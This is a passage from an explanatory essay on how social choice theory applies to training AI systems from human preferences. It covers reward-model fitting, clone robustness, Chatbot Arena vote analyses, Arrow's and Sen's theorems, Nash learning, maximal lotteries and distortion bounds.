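Many developers would rather keep the usual loss and change something else. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) examines two ways to do this. It treats written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. This makes unanimity more important, since a handful of principles will often rank two answers the same way, while hundreds of people rarely do. If unanimity is violated, an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful could get the higher score.

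Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model is not a general remedy. For scores that are polynomials in the features, of any fixed degree, they construct a case with two features and three voters in which the best fit contradicts all three voters. The construction needs eight answers for degree two and 112 for degree ten. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters.

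These proofs start with a fixed model and then choose answers on which it fails. For any given set of distinct answers, however, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one whatever score fits best, so with complete and equal comparisons the ranking again matches Borda's and respects unanimity. The proofs also assume that the features stay fixed during training, whereas developers often adjust them along with the rest of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that deeper networks and the transformers used in chatbots have the same weakness.

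Their other approach is to change the data. With linear scores, a comparison affects the fit only through the difference between the two answers' features, which has a direction and a length. In the invented example, the difference between C and D has so little influence because it is very short. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit always respects unanimity, even for answers outside the data, if the feature differences cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. The result also requires at least two voters with different directions. The loss must be convex, differentiable and bounded below, never fall as the disagreement grows, and be rising at a tie.

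The proof uses the symmetry of such data. For weights of a given size, a voter's loss depends only on the angle between the reward model's weights and the voter's own, and it falls as the angle shrinks. If the model's weights went against a direction that every voter likes, one could rotate them towards that direction, without changing their size, in a way that reduced the angle to every voter's weights. Every voter's loss would then fall, so the original weights were not the best fit.

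Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths of the differences vary with direction. Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the invented example, this alone makes the weight on accuracy positive. Even coverage is harder to achieve, and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Developers also have to decide how to measure the features, because whether the coverage is even depends on the units used.

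Even with ideal data, the fit can contradict a ranking on which the majorities agree. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If each voter holds one of two sets of weights, respecting every majority means adopting the first set in full when 51 per cent of voters hold it, and the second in full when that share falls to 49 per cent. The ordinary fit gives weights between the two, which shift gradually as the shares change.

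## Near-identical answers in chatbot comparisons and training data

People often compare answers from one chatbot or versions of it, so many of the answers are nearly the same. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to concentrate its probability on a few typical answers, which it rephrases, reorders or pads. Developers can remove exact duplicates before training, but near-copies are harder to catch. When near-copies are on offer, a model that assumes Luce's axiom misdescribes how people choose, as Debreu's example showed. Separately, the number of near-copies in the data can determine which answer gets the highest score, even if nobody's preferences change.

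### Votes between related chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard gives each chatbot one Bradley–Terry score. In a preprint dated November 2026, Bakshi and colleagues tested whether these scores predict votes between closely related models, using 1.8 million votes on 129 models cast from April 2023 to August 2024. For example, the results of the large and small versions of Meta's Llama 3 against the same other models imply that the large one should win 60.3 per cent of the votes between the two, excluding ties. It won 64.7 per cent of 7,797 such votes.

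To measure such gaps, Bakshi and colleagues add a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that i beats j = k · (s(i) − s(j)),

where s(i) is the score of model i. They call k the pair's *decisiveness*. With k = 1 this is the ordinary model. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55 per cent becomes 57, and one of 70 per cent becomes 76.

If every pair had its own k, it would be impossible to separate the multipliers from the scores using the votes. Bakshi and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs by relationship before looking at any votes, using the models' public names and documentation. They set k to 1 for unrelated models and used maximum likelihood to estimate all the scores together with one multiplier for each kind of related pair. The main analysis excludes ties and pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, which leaves 1.14 million votes.

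| Relationship | Pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 (95% interval) | k, 2025 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

The more closely related the models, the more decisive the votes, as the nested logit requires. The intervals for 2023–24 come from resampling whole families of models, which is more cautious than resampling single pairs. The last column uses a later set of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. That set is too small to establish the effect for each relationship separately, but when Bakshi and colleagues tested all three multipliers together on pairs with at least 30 votes, the Bradley–Terry model fitted significantly worse (p = 0.004).

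### Checks and other explanations

The size of the effect depends most on how ties are treated. Visitors called a tie in 44 per cent of votes between versions of one model, against 35 per cent for unrelated models. In a statistical model that keeps all the ties, the multiplier for versions falls to 1.21, while those for sizes and labs hardly change, at 1.23 and 1.13. When visitors do pick a winner between near-copies, they agree on it more than the scores predict.

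The multipliers are still 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13 when every model gets a separate score for each week. This check accounts for timing, which could have produced the same pattern because Arena tests a new model heavily after its launch, often against its predecessor, and both models and visitors change over time. Unrelated models that joined within two weeks of each other have a multiplier of 0.99, so joining at about the same time does not by itself make votes more decisive. The multipliers also stay above 1 for English requests, for coding requests and for all non-coding requests.

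Votes are more often decisive when the two answers have similar wording. Once wording is taken into account, knowing the models' relationship adds almost nothing to the prediction in the 2025 data, but it still helps in the earlier data. Similarity of meaning is a weaker predictor in both. These results are consistent with people judging near-copies on the few details that differ, but they don't prove it. Voters may also disagree about qualities that related models share. If some voters like a lab's chatty style and others dislike it, their disagreement affects votes between that lab's models and models without that style, but not votes between two chatty models. Bakshi and colleagues cannot separate this effect from that of similarity within a single vote.

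The effect hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole, because about 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models. Correcting for relationships changes a model's rating by 2.2 Elo points on average and by no more than 8. An 8-point change would shift the odds in an even contest to about 51 to 49. No model moves more than three places in the ranking, and no two related models swap order.

The error matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues held back from the fit, the ordinary scores made the log-odds between related models about 9 per cent too small, so a predicted win rate of 60 per cent should have been about 61. The average error is therefore small, though it can be larger for a particular pair of versions. The simplest remedy is to compare the two versions directly. In simulations based on the fitted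 model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, whereas votes against other opponents left a bias of about 2.5 points however many there were. Reusing the multipliers from old data is less promising, because Bakshi and colleagues could not establish that this improved head-to-head predictions for newer models.

### Adding a third answer

Arena visitors see only two answers at a time, so we can use their votes to test the product rule but not whether the odds of choosing one answer over another stay constant when more answers are added. To test that, Bakshi and colleagues used four AI models as judges. Eight chatbots answered 200 requests, and the judges made 138,400 judgements in total, each time picking the best answer from a menu of two or three.

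The important comparison is between two menus of three models that share a chatbot and an unrelated rival. The third model is either a sibling of the chatbot or another unrelated model about as strong as the sibling. Luce's axiom requires the odds of choosing the rival over the chatbot to be the same on both menus. Those odds were about 11 per cent higher with the sibling present (95 per cent interval, 5 to 17 per cent), so the sibling took votes disproportionately from the chatbot it resembles.

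Most of this seems to come from combining different requests. Siblings tend to do well on the same requests, so the pooled odds can change even if the judges obey Luce's axiom on each one, just as the odds changed when the restaurant combined two groups of diners. When Bakshi and colleagues compared the menus request by request, the odds rose by only 3 per cent, with an interval from −3 to 9 per cent, and the increase was clear for two of the four judges. The evidence from people is even weaker. In an older data set, 1,396 participants rated up to four answers on one screen, and the shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

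The Arena result also does not show that reward models make the same error, because a reward model scores one answer to one request rather than a chatbot's performance across many requests. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. The multiplier for two summaries by the same model was 1.17, but it fell to 1.02 in the part of the data that developers had used for training. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

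### Cats, felines and dogs

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had already argued that Luce's axiom can lead training to reward answers that most people don't want. In their example, the possible answers are "cat", "feline" and "dog". Suppose 60 per cent of people want a cat and don't care which word the system uses, and the other 40 per cent want a dog.

| | Cat | Feline | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
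| Share of choices from all three | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Luce's weight | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted share against "dog" alone | 43% | 43% | – |
| True share against "dog" alone | 60% | 60% | – |

A reward model that fits Luce's formula to choices from all three gives "dog" the highest score, so a system trained to maximise the score will answer "dog", although most people want a cat. This happens even with a larger majority if there are enough synonyms. If 90 per cent wanted a cat but divided their choices equally among ten words for it, each word would get 9 per cent and "dog" would win with 10 per cent.

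Whether the problem occurs depends on the query format and the training method. If people compare the answers in pairs, "cat" and "feline" each beat "dog" with 60 per cent of the vote, and the Bradley–Terry model fits these results correctly. According to Xu and colleagues, ordinary reward learning therefore fails in this way only when a query offers three or more answers. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, which trains the system on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Two other methods, inclusive learning and SLiC, can fail even with pairs.

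Training on pairs can fail if it treats the system's probability of producing each word as that word's Luce weight. Suppose 60 per cent of people now prefer a dog. To match the votes, "cat" and "feline" must each be two-thirds as probable as "dog", so the system chooses a cat word 57 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimisation avoids this because it uses the change in each word's probability from its value before training.

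It also helps if people rank all three answers and the developers break the rankings into pairs. Each cat word is then above "dog" in 60 per cent of the rankings, so the fit is again correct. If the developers record only the favourite and count it as beating both the others, "dog" beats "cat" by 40 to 30.

Xu and colleagues complain that assuming Luce's axiom holds back new query formats. Later work suggests that larger menus are worth having if developers change the model. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and others that asking people to pick the best of three answers can, under suitable conditions, identify almost everything about how their preferences for different answers are correlated. Asking them only to compare pairs cannot do this. Best-of-three queries thus provide the information needed to replace a model with constant odds, even though they give misleading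 results when used with that model.

### Independence of clones

The second problem can arise even if nobody sees more than two answers. Voting theorists usually call variants *clones*, meaning alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that a voting rule should be *independent of clones*. Adding or removing a clone may change which clone wins, but it must not help or hurt the clones as a group, or change which other candidate wins.

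The Borda count violates this condition, and so does a Bradley–Terry fit, which ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count when every pair has equal weight. Suppose a chatbot gives three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Sixty per cent of people rank them romance, art, food, while 25 per cent rank them art, romance, food, and 15 per cent rank them art, food, romance. The developers then add a second food answer, which everyone finds exactly as good as the first.

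| | Share against romance | Share against art | Share against each food answer | Total with one food answer | Total with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 0.60 | 0.85 | **1.45** | 2.30 |
| Art | 0.40 | – | 1.00 | 1.40 | **2.40** |
| Each food answer | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Romance scores 0.09 above art when there is one food answer and 0.16 below art when there are two. The second food answer adds no information about romance or art, but it gives art another answer that it easily beats. Someone who wanted the chatbot to talk about art could produce this result by submitting more answers about food, without casting any false votes.

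Copies can shift the scores like this only because the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If they did, the same scores would match every pair, no matter how often each pair occurred. In the example with cats and dogs, the votes on pairs fit perfectly, so adding more words for "cat" doesn't shift the scores (apart from the effect of any penalty on large scores). Luce's model fails in that example only when people choose from more than two options. With the descriptions of Paris, it fails even on pairs, and the mix of answers determines which pairs the fitted scores predict badly.

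Adding an answer can change which one a system chooses even if the new answer is not a copy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes a simulation with two options, in which ordinary RLHF trained a system to almost always choose B, the majority's favourite. When the data included a third option, the system almost always chose R instead. A maximal lottery chose B both times. But maximal lotteries can also change when an option is added, as in Condorcet's cycle. Their composition-consistency protects them against exact clones but not, according to Halpern and colleagues, against near-copies, however close. A near-copy that appeals to slightly more people than the original may narrowly beat a rival that the original narrowly lost to, and that can change the whole lottery.

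### Weighting answers by how much space they represent

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt Tideman's independence of clones to training data. They represent answers as points, with similar answers close together. Training is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any limit above zero, adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes no existing score by more than that limit and gives the two near-copies almost the same score. They prove that the usual Bradley–Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, lacks this property.

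Their remedy gives each answer x a weight w(x), the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to x than to any other answer in the data. The scores then minimise

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where p(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y, the first sum is over ordered pairs of answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer in a crowded region represents little of the space, so its comparisons count for less.

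In one of their illustrations, the space is a square, and the data contain answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). These answers have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025, so together they have about the same weight as the original had alone. In the Paris example, if the two food answers share the weight of one, the totals return to 1.45 and 1.40, and romance leads again.

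Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones (near-identical answers) if each person's scores change only gradually from one answer to a nearby one and the data give the population's true vote shares on every pair of answers.

This is because a near-copy gets almost the same votes as the original against every other answer and shares the original's weight, so the quantity to be minimised hardly changes.

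Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies to the data moved the ordinary fit's highest average score from romance to art, while the weighted fit's scores stayed roughly the same. The example used one request and simulated readers and was designed to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is in practice.

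### What the guarantee depends on

The weighted fit still ranks answers by a form of Borda count, but it draws the imaginary rival from the whole space instead of from the data. Developers therefore have to define the space. In the Paris example, romance comes first if food has less than 40 per cent of the total weight, and art comes first if food has more. Food's weight now depends on the size of the food region rather than the number of food answers. That size depends on how the developers turn text into points, measure distance and draw the outer boundary. Halpern and colleagues say this moves the burden from finding duplicates to specifying when two answers count as close.

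Closeness in such a space can also be misleading. Two answers to a medical question may be identical except that one recommends ten times the dose. A measure based mainly on wording would place them close together, but people would judge them very differently, which violates the theorem's assumption of gradual change.

The theorem also relies on people splitting almost evenly between near-copies, because Procaccia and colleagues assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model. The bus with the free newspaper violates this assumption, since nearly everyone prefers it to the otherwise identical bus. The Arena multipliers are less of a problem for the theorem, because even if votes between near-copies are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores imply, they still approach an even split as the quality gap shrinks.

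Developers rarely have enough votes on every pair of answers, because a newly generated answer often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar answers and treating each group as one alternative, but that again requires deciding what counts as similar.

Giving near-copies less weight can also conflict with other aims. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that in the original example of a linear reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference, the model misranked two near-copies. Their remedy, dividing each difference in features by its length, gives comparisons between near-copies more influence, whereas the clone-robust weights give them less. A developer who combines the two methods therefore can't assume that either guarantee will still hold.

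## Does Arrow's theorem limit what AI training can do?

Several methods in the last two sections repair a particular fault in reward models, but Arrow's theorem implies that no method of combining rankings can meet all his conditions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) draws a much stronger conclusion from this theorem and a related one by Sen, that RLHF cannot align a single AI system with everyone by democratic means. The argument has six steps.

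1. RLHF turns several people's rankings of possible answers into one collective preference.
2. A democratic method of doing this must produce a transitive result, respect unanimity, satisfy Arrow's independence and have no dictator.
3. It must do so whatever rankings people have.
4. By Arrow's theorem, no method can do all this when there are three or more answers.
5. A democratic method must also let at least two people decide matters private to them. By Sen's theorem, no method that handles every profile can do this and respect unanimity.
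6. So no democratic method can align one system with everyone.

Mishra applies Arrow's theorem without stating the third step, and describes the result as the absence of a "unique" voting rule. The theorem shows that no voting rule meets Arrow's conditions, so it concerns existence rather than uniqueness.

Different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. In Mishra's example, 30 per cent of people rank three answers ABC, 45 per cent BCA and 25 per cent CAB. B wins if the rule counts only first places. But if the rule eliminates C for having the fewest first places, its votes go to A, which beats B by 55 to 45. (Mishra gives these two winners the other way round.) Two developers who hired the same people but used different rules could therefore train different systems.

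### Sen's theorem and private matters

Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for choosing among alternatives can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work for every profile of individual preferences. It must never choose an alternative when everyone prefers some other one. And for each of at least two people, that person's preference must prevail on some pair of alternatives that differ only in something private to that person.

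Suppose a chatbot can use coarse language with Ann only, with Ben only or with neither. Ann prefers neither, then Ann only, then Ben only, because she dislikes coarse language but would rather put up with it herself than have Ben enjoy it. Ben prefers Ann only, then Ben only, then neither.

| Comparison | Who decides | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither or Ann only | Ann, who prefers neither | Ann only |
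| Neither or Ben only | Ben, who prefers Ben only | Neither |
| Ann only or Ben only | Both prefer Ann only | Ben only |

This leaves no option to choose. The example follows Sen's, which was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The conflict arises because Ann and Ben each care about the language the chatbot uses with the other. If each cared only about their own conversations, the chatbot could use coarse language with Ben alone, and both would be satisfied.

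In Mishra's version, two raters disagree about how a chatbot should describe a political party. From best to worst, one ranks the answers "it's complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "it's complicated", "fascist". These rankings do not produce Sen's conflict. If the first rater decides between "it's complicated" and "fascist", and the second between "not fascist" and "it's complicated", then "not fascist" wins, and there is no answer that both raters prefer to it. An answer that everybody receives also does not seem private to one rater.

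Sen's theorem is sound, but it shows only that some preference profiles lead to a conflict. It therefore doesn't support Mishra's claim that every system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

### One answer, one system

A chatbot has to produce answers, but it does not have to rank them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest treating probability distributions over answers as the alternatives. They argue that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out something that matters to one side. A rule could also select several answers and have the chatbot list them together. However, they note that giving up the ranking is not enough to avoid impossibility results, since a theorem similar to Arrow's applies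 to rules that select only a winner or a set of winners. Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries avoid these results by using chance.

Developers could also build different systems for different groups of users, as Mishra recommends. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. Grouping users this way may reduce disagreement, but Arrow's theorem applies to any group of two or more people with three or more alternatives. It therefore applies to a chatbot for schoolteachers just as it does to one for the world, and only a separate system for each person avoids it completely.

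Separate systems also have drawbacks. According to Halpern and colleagues, personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may conflict.

### Which preferences can occur, and what people report

People mostly agree on the answer to an arithmetic problem. On other requests they may differ along a single dimension, such as how long an answer should be, and then majority voting gives a consistent ranking. But most answers differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to restrict the range of possible preferences. In the model that Ge and colleagues studied, each person ranks answers by a weighted sum of the answers' features. If there are at least as many features as answers, and the answers' feature vectors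 are linearly independent, every possible ranking results from some set of weights. A reward model built on a large language model can have thousands of features, so the weighted-sum assumption alone rules out little for a handful of answers.

Developers could also ask for ratings instead of comparisons. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person rates an answer 3 out of 10 and two others rate it 6, for an average of 5. If the first person rates it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to what that person thinks it deserves. Using the median removes this incentive to exaggerate, since it is 6 either way, but discards most of the information about how strong people's preferences are. Averaging also requires comparing one person's scale with another's, as adding utilities does.

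Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the research since Arrow that, in general, a group limited to rankings must weaken the remaining condition, Arrow's independence, to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Ordinary RLHF already weakens it, because its scores follow the Borda count when developers can fit them freely. Mishra's second step therefore requires full independence, which ordinary RLHF never provided and which Maskin and others have given reasons not to want.

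### How training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two settings in detail:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed list of candidates | Unlimited requests and answers, of which people judge a sample |
| Voters | A fixed electorate | Hired raters, who may not represent the users |
| Ballots | Often a full ranking | A few comparisons from each rater |
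| Result | One winner or several | A score for any answer, including new ones |

Training involves a second problem besides Arrow's, because a developer has to estimate people's rankings from scattered comparisons. Dai and Fleisig call this estimation problem generalisation and Arrow's problem aggregation, and say that research on RLHF has concentrated almost entirely on generalisation.

The distinction also affects what Arrow's independence condition would forbid. Suppose nobody has compared answers x and y, but many people have compared each of them with z. Using those comparisons to estimate how people would rank x against y is ordinary statistics. Arrow's condition applies only once people's preferences between x and y are known, and it then forbids using the comparisons with z to order the two. A reward model uses the same comparisons both to estimate people's preferences and to order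 the answers, without separating the two steps.

Dai and Fleisig restate several voting conditions for this setting. Their version of unanimity covers people who never rated anything and answers that no rater saw. If everyone in the population prefers answer x to answer y by more than a given margin, x must score higher than y by more than that margin. A developer would have to make strong assumptions about the unseen people and answers to guarantee this.

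Their version of the Condorcet condition departs further from the original. It requires x to score higher when the average strength of preference favours x, whereas Condorcet counted votes. In the earlier example of 70 people who slightly prefer A and 30 who strongly prefer B, this version can require B to score higher, although A has the majority.

They think strategic voting is less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because RLHF has so many alternatives and produces a set of scores instead of a single winner. They cite work on classifiers by Hardt and colleagues, in which about 10 per cent of the raters had to act together to change the result substantially. A coordinated campaign of that size is still conceivable where anyone can submit feedback.

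### The choice that remains

A pessimist can accept these replies but answer that each gives something up. A developer who fits an ordinary reward model gives up independence, and one who uses a lottery gives up a collective ranking of the answers, even if nobody at the company ever discussed the choice.

In the earlier election with 21 voters, three respectable rules picked three different winners, so whoever chose the rule would also have chosen the winner. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell how much it reflects the voters' opinions and how much the rule.

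This is a good argument for Mishra's proposal that developers publish their voting rules, for instance in the model cards that describe their systems, but it doesn't establish that democratic training is impossible. Conitzer and colleagues go further and propose a separate aggregation step. A jury ranks the answers to each request, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model trains on the combined ranking. Outsiders could then examine the rule and argue for another. The procedure costs more because several people have to judge the same answers. Publishing the rule also would not reveal other decisions that affect the result, such as who the raters are and which answers they compare.

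### Nash learning from human feedback

One way to change what training produces is *Nash learning from human feedback*. It replaces the reward model, which scores one answer at a time, with a model that takes two answers and predicts how many people would prefer the first. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that people prefer an answer from system π to one from system π′. Training looks for the system with the best worst case,

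π\* = the π that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′.

No system can guarantee a win rate above one half, because a rival could copy it exactly, but the best system does guarantee one half. In practice, developers approximate this best system by training a system against answers from its own earlier versions. Halpern and colleagues note that the result is a maximal lottery when there is a single request with finitely many answers and no penalty for departing from the system's earlier behaviour.

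In Mishra's example, A beats B with 55 per cent of the vote, B beats C with 75 per cent and C beats A with 70 per cent. The two methods treat this cycle very differently:

| | Total share of wins | Order by reward | Probability under Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85 | Third | 50% |
| B | 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20 | First | 40% |
| C | 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95 | Second | 10% |

A system trained only to maximise reward would always answer B, although most people prefer A to B. Nash learning produces A half the time, because always answering B would lose to A. Adding the usual penalty shifts the equilibrium, but there is still exactly one.

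Nash learning does not solve the problem of minorities. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to every other, the trained model gives that answer every time (again without a penalty), and the other 49 per cent never get the answer they prefer. Nash learning also depends on the preference model's predictions for pairs that nobody has compared.

### Robust lotteries

Maximal lotteries also depend on who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* illustrates this with three chatbots and two groups of users. English speakers rank the chatbots 1, 2, 3. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, but also 3 to 1, so their votes form a cycle. Each of these majorities is 80 to 20.

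If 51 per cent of the votes come from English speakers, chatbot 1 beats both rivals and the maximal lottery always chooses it. If that share falls by two percentage points, to 49 per cent, the pooled votes form a cycle, and the probability of choosing chatbot 1 drops from 100 to 49.5 per cent. Chatbot 3 is then also chosen with probability 49.5 per cent.

The analyst chooses a range of possible mixtures of the groups, and a *robust lottery* maximises the worst result over that range. The narrowest range contains only the observed mixture and gives the ordinary maximal lottery. The widest contains every mixture, and in this example the robust lottery then chooses chatbot 1 two-thirds of the time and chatbot 2 one-third. This lottery wins at least 40 per cent of votes against any rival in either group, whereas chatbot 1 alone wins only 20 per cent against chatbot 3 among Spanish speakers.

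The 2026 work tested this on 37,109 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast on 23 models between April and July 2025. It grouped the votes by whether the request was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery for every mixture of languages also gave some to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it slightly in the best-served ones. The gap between the win rates on the votes used and the votes held back fell from about 6 per cent to 2. The smaller gap means the result is more stable, but it doesn't show that people like the answers more, because spreading probability evenly over all the models would probably shrink the gap too.

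The evidence that language groups disagree is weaker than it looks. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two language groups drawn at random (with larger groups more likely) had opposite majorities 42 to 47 per cent of the time. But these five are the most extreme of the 253 possible pairs among 23 models, so they would show some disagreement by chance. In the most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, the Chinese majority rests on 5 votes and the Russian one on 10.

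Robust lotteries also violate population-consistency, one of the two conditions that single out the maximal lottery. A lottery can be the best choice for each of two populations but not for their union. The method protects only the groups the analyst identified, so a minority within the English speakers gets no protection.

### Pluralistic leaderboards

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) try to represent minorities without naming them in advance. In their opening example, 60 per cent of users rank six chatbots ABCDEF and 40 per cent rank them FEDCBA. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard ranks them ABCDEF. If users try the top three, the minority find only the three chatbots they like least.

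Haghtalab and colleagues then describe a second population of ten equal groups with different rankings. It produces exactly the same vote shares on every pair as the first, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C, so the same top three suits them well. No method that uses only pooled votes on pairs, including maximal lotteries and the Bradley–Terry model, can distinguish the two populations.

Their standard of fairness is *local stability*. A list of k chatbots is locally stable if, for every chatbot left off it, at most 1/k of users prefer that chatbot to everything on the list. In the first population, 40 per cent of users prefer F to A, B and C. This is more than a third, so the list ABC is not locally stable, but ABF is. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, its top k chatbots form a locally stable list.

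The method finds such lists by collecting several comparisons from each user, estimating which users the current list serves badly, and adding chatbots for them. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for any one excluded chatbot, the share of users who prefer it to every chatbot on the list can be kept to about 16/k. This guarantees nothing for lists of 16 or fewer, because the limit is then at least 100 per cent. The guarantee for whole rankings is about four times weaker.

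The practical case therefore rests on simulations. In one, Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from Chatbot Arena and the 20 largest categories of request. They treated each category as a group of simulated users whose rankings vary randomly around the Bradley–Terry ranking for that category. When rankings within a group varied very little, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five models. With more variation it did so only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it did not do so at all. Both of their methods were locally stable at every level of variation.

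Real people don't divide so neatly, since the same person may ask for code in the morning and a poem in the evening. The methods also need to choose each user's next comparison based on earlier ones, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run them on the votes Arena had already collected.

### What votes lose about strength of preference

Votes on pairs also hide how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied how much average utility this can cost, and Halpern and colleagues report their bounds. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, on a scale common to everyone, and chooses x over y with probability

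σ(η(u(x) − u(y))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), as before, and η measures how sharply people distinguish between answers. With η = 20, for example, someone who values x 0.1 above y chooses it 88 per cent of the time. The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility that any system could achieve, divided by the average utility of the system that the method produces, in the worst case consistent with the votes.

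An invented example with η = 20 shows how large the loss can be:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.012 | 0 | 56% |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | Almost zero |
| Everyone (average) | 0.011 | 0.1 | 50.4% |

A narrowly wins the vote, so reward learning and Nash learning both choose it if there is no penalty, even though B's average utility is about nine times as high. The votes would be the same if everybody were almost indifferent but valued A very slightly more, and then A would be the right choice.

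For large η, the bounds are as follows:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning, without a penalty | At least about η, and at most a constant times η² |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Any method that gets one comparison from each person | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning is therefore about as good as any method can be in the worst case, given one comparison per person. Its guarantee still holds under the usual penalty if it is compared only with systems that stay equally close to the starting point. The lower limit for all methods can hold only when there are many possible answers, because picking one of m answers at random always achieves at least 1/m of the best average. A chatbot has so many possible answers that 1/m is a weak guarantee.

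These are worst-case limits, and they don't show how much utility ordinary training loses in practice. They also assume that people's utilities can be compared and that only the average matters. Arrow rejected the first assumption, and many people would reject the second. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are the same, but someone who cares about equality will prefer the first answer.

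A single comparison from each person is not enough for that kind of judgement, because indifference and firm disagreement can produce the same data. Halpern and colleagues report two studies, by Chidambaram and others and by Ge and others, which found that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the population's mix of preferences, under mild conditions on how those preferences are structured. Developers could then choose a balance between the average and equality that they were prepared to defend.
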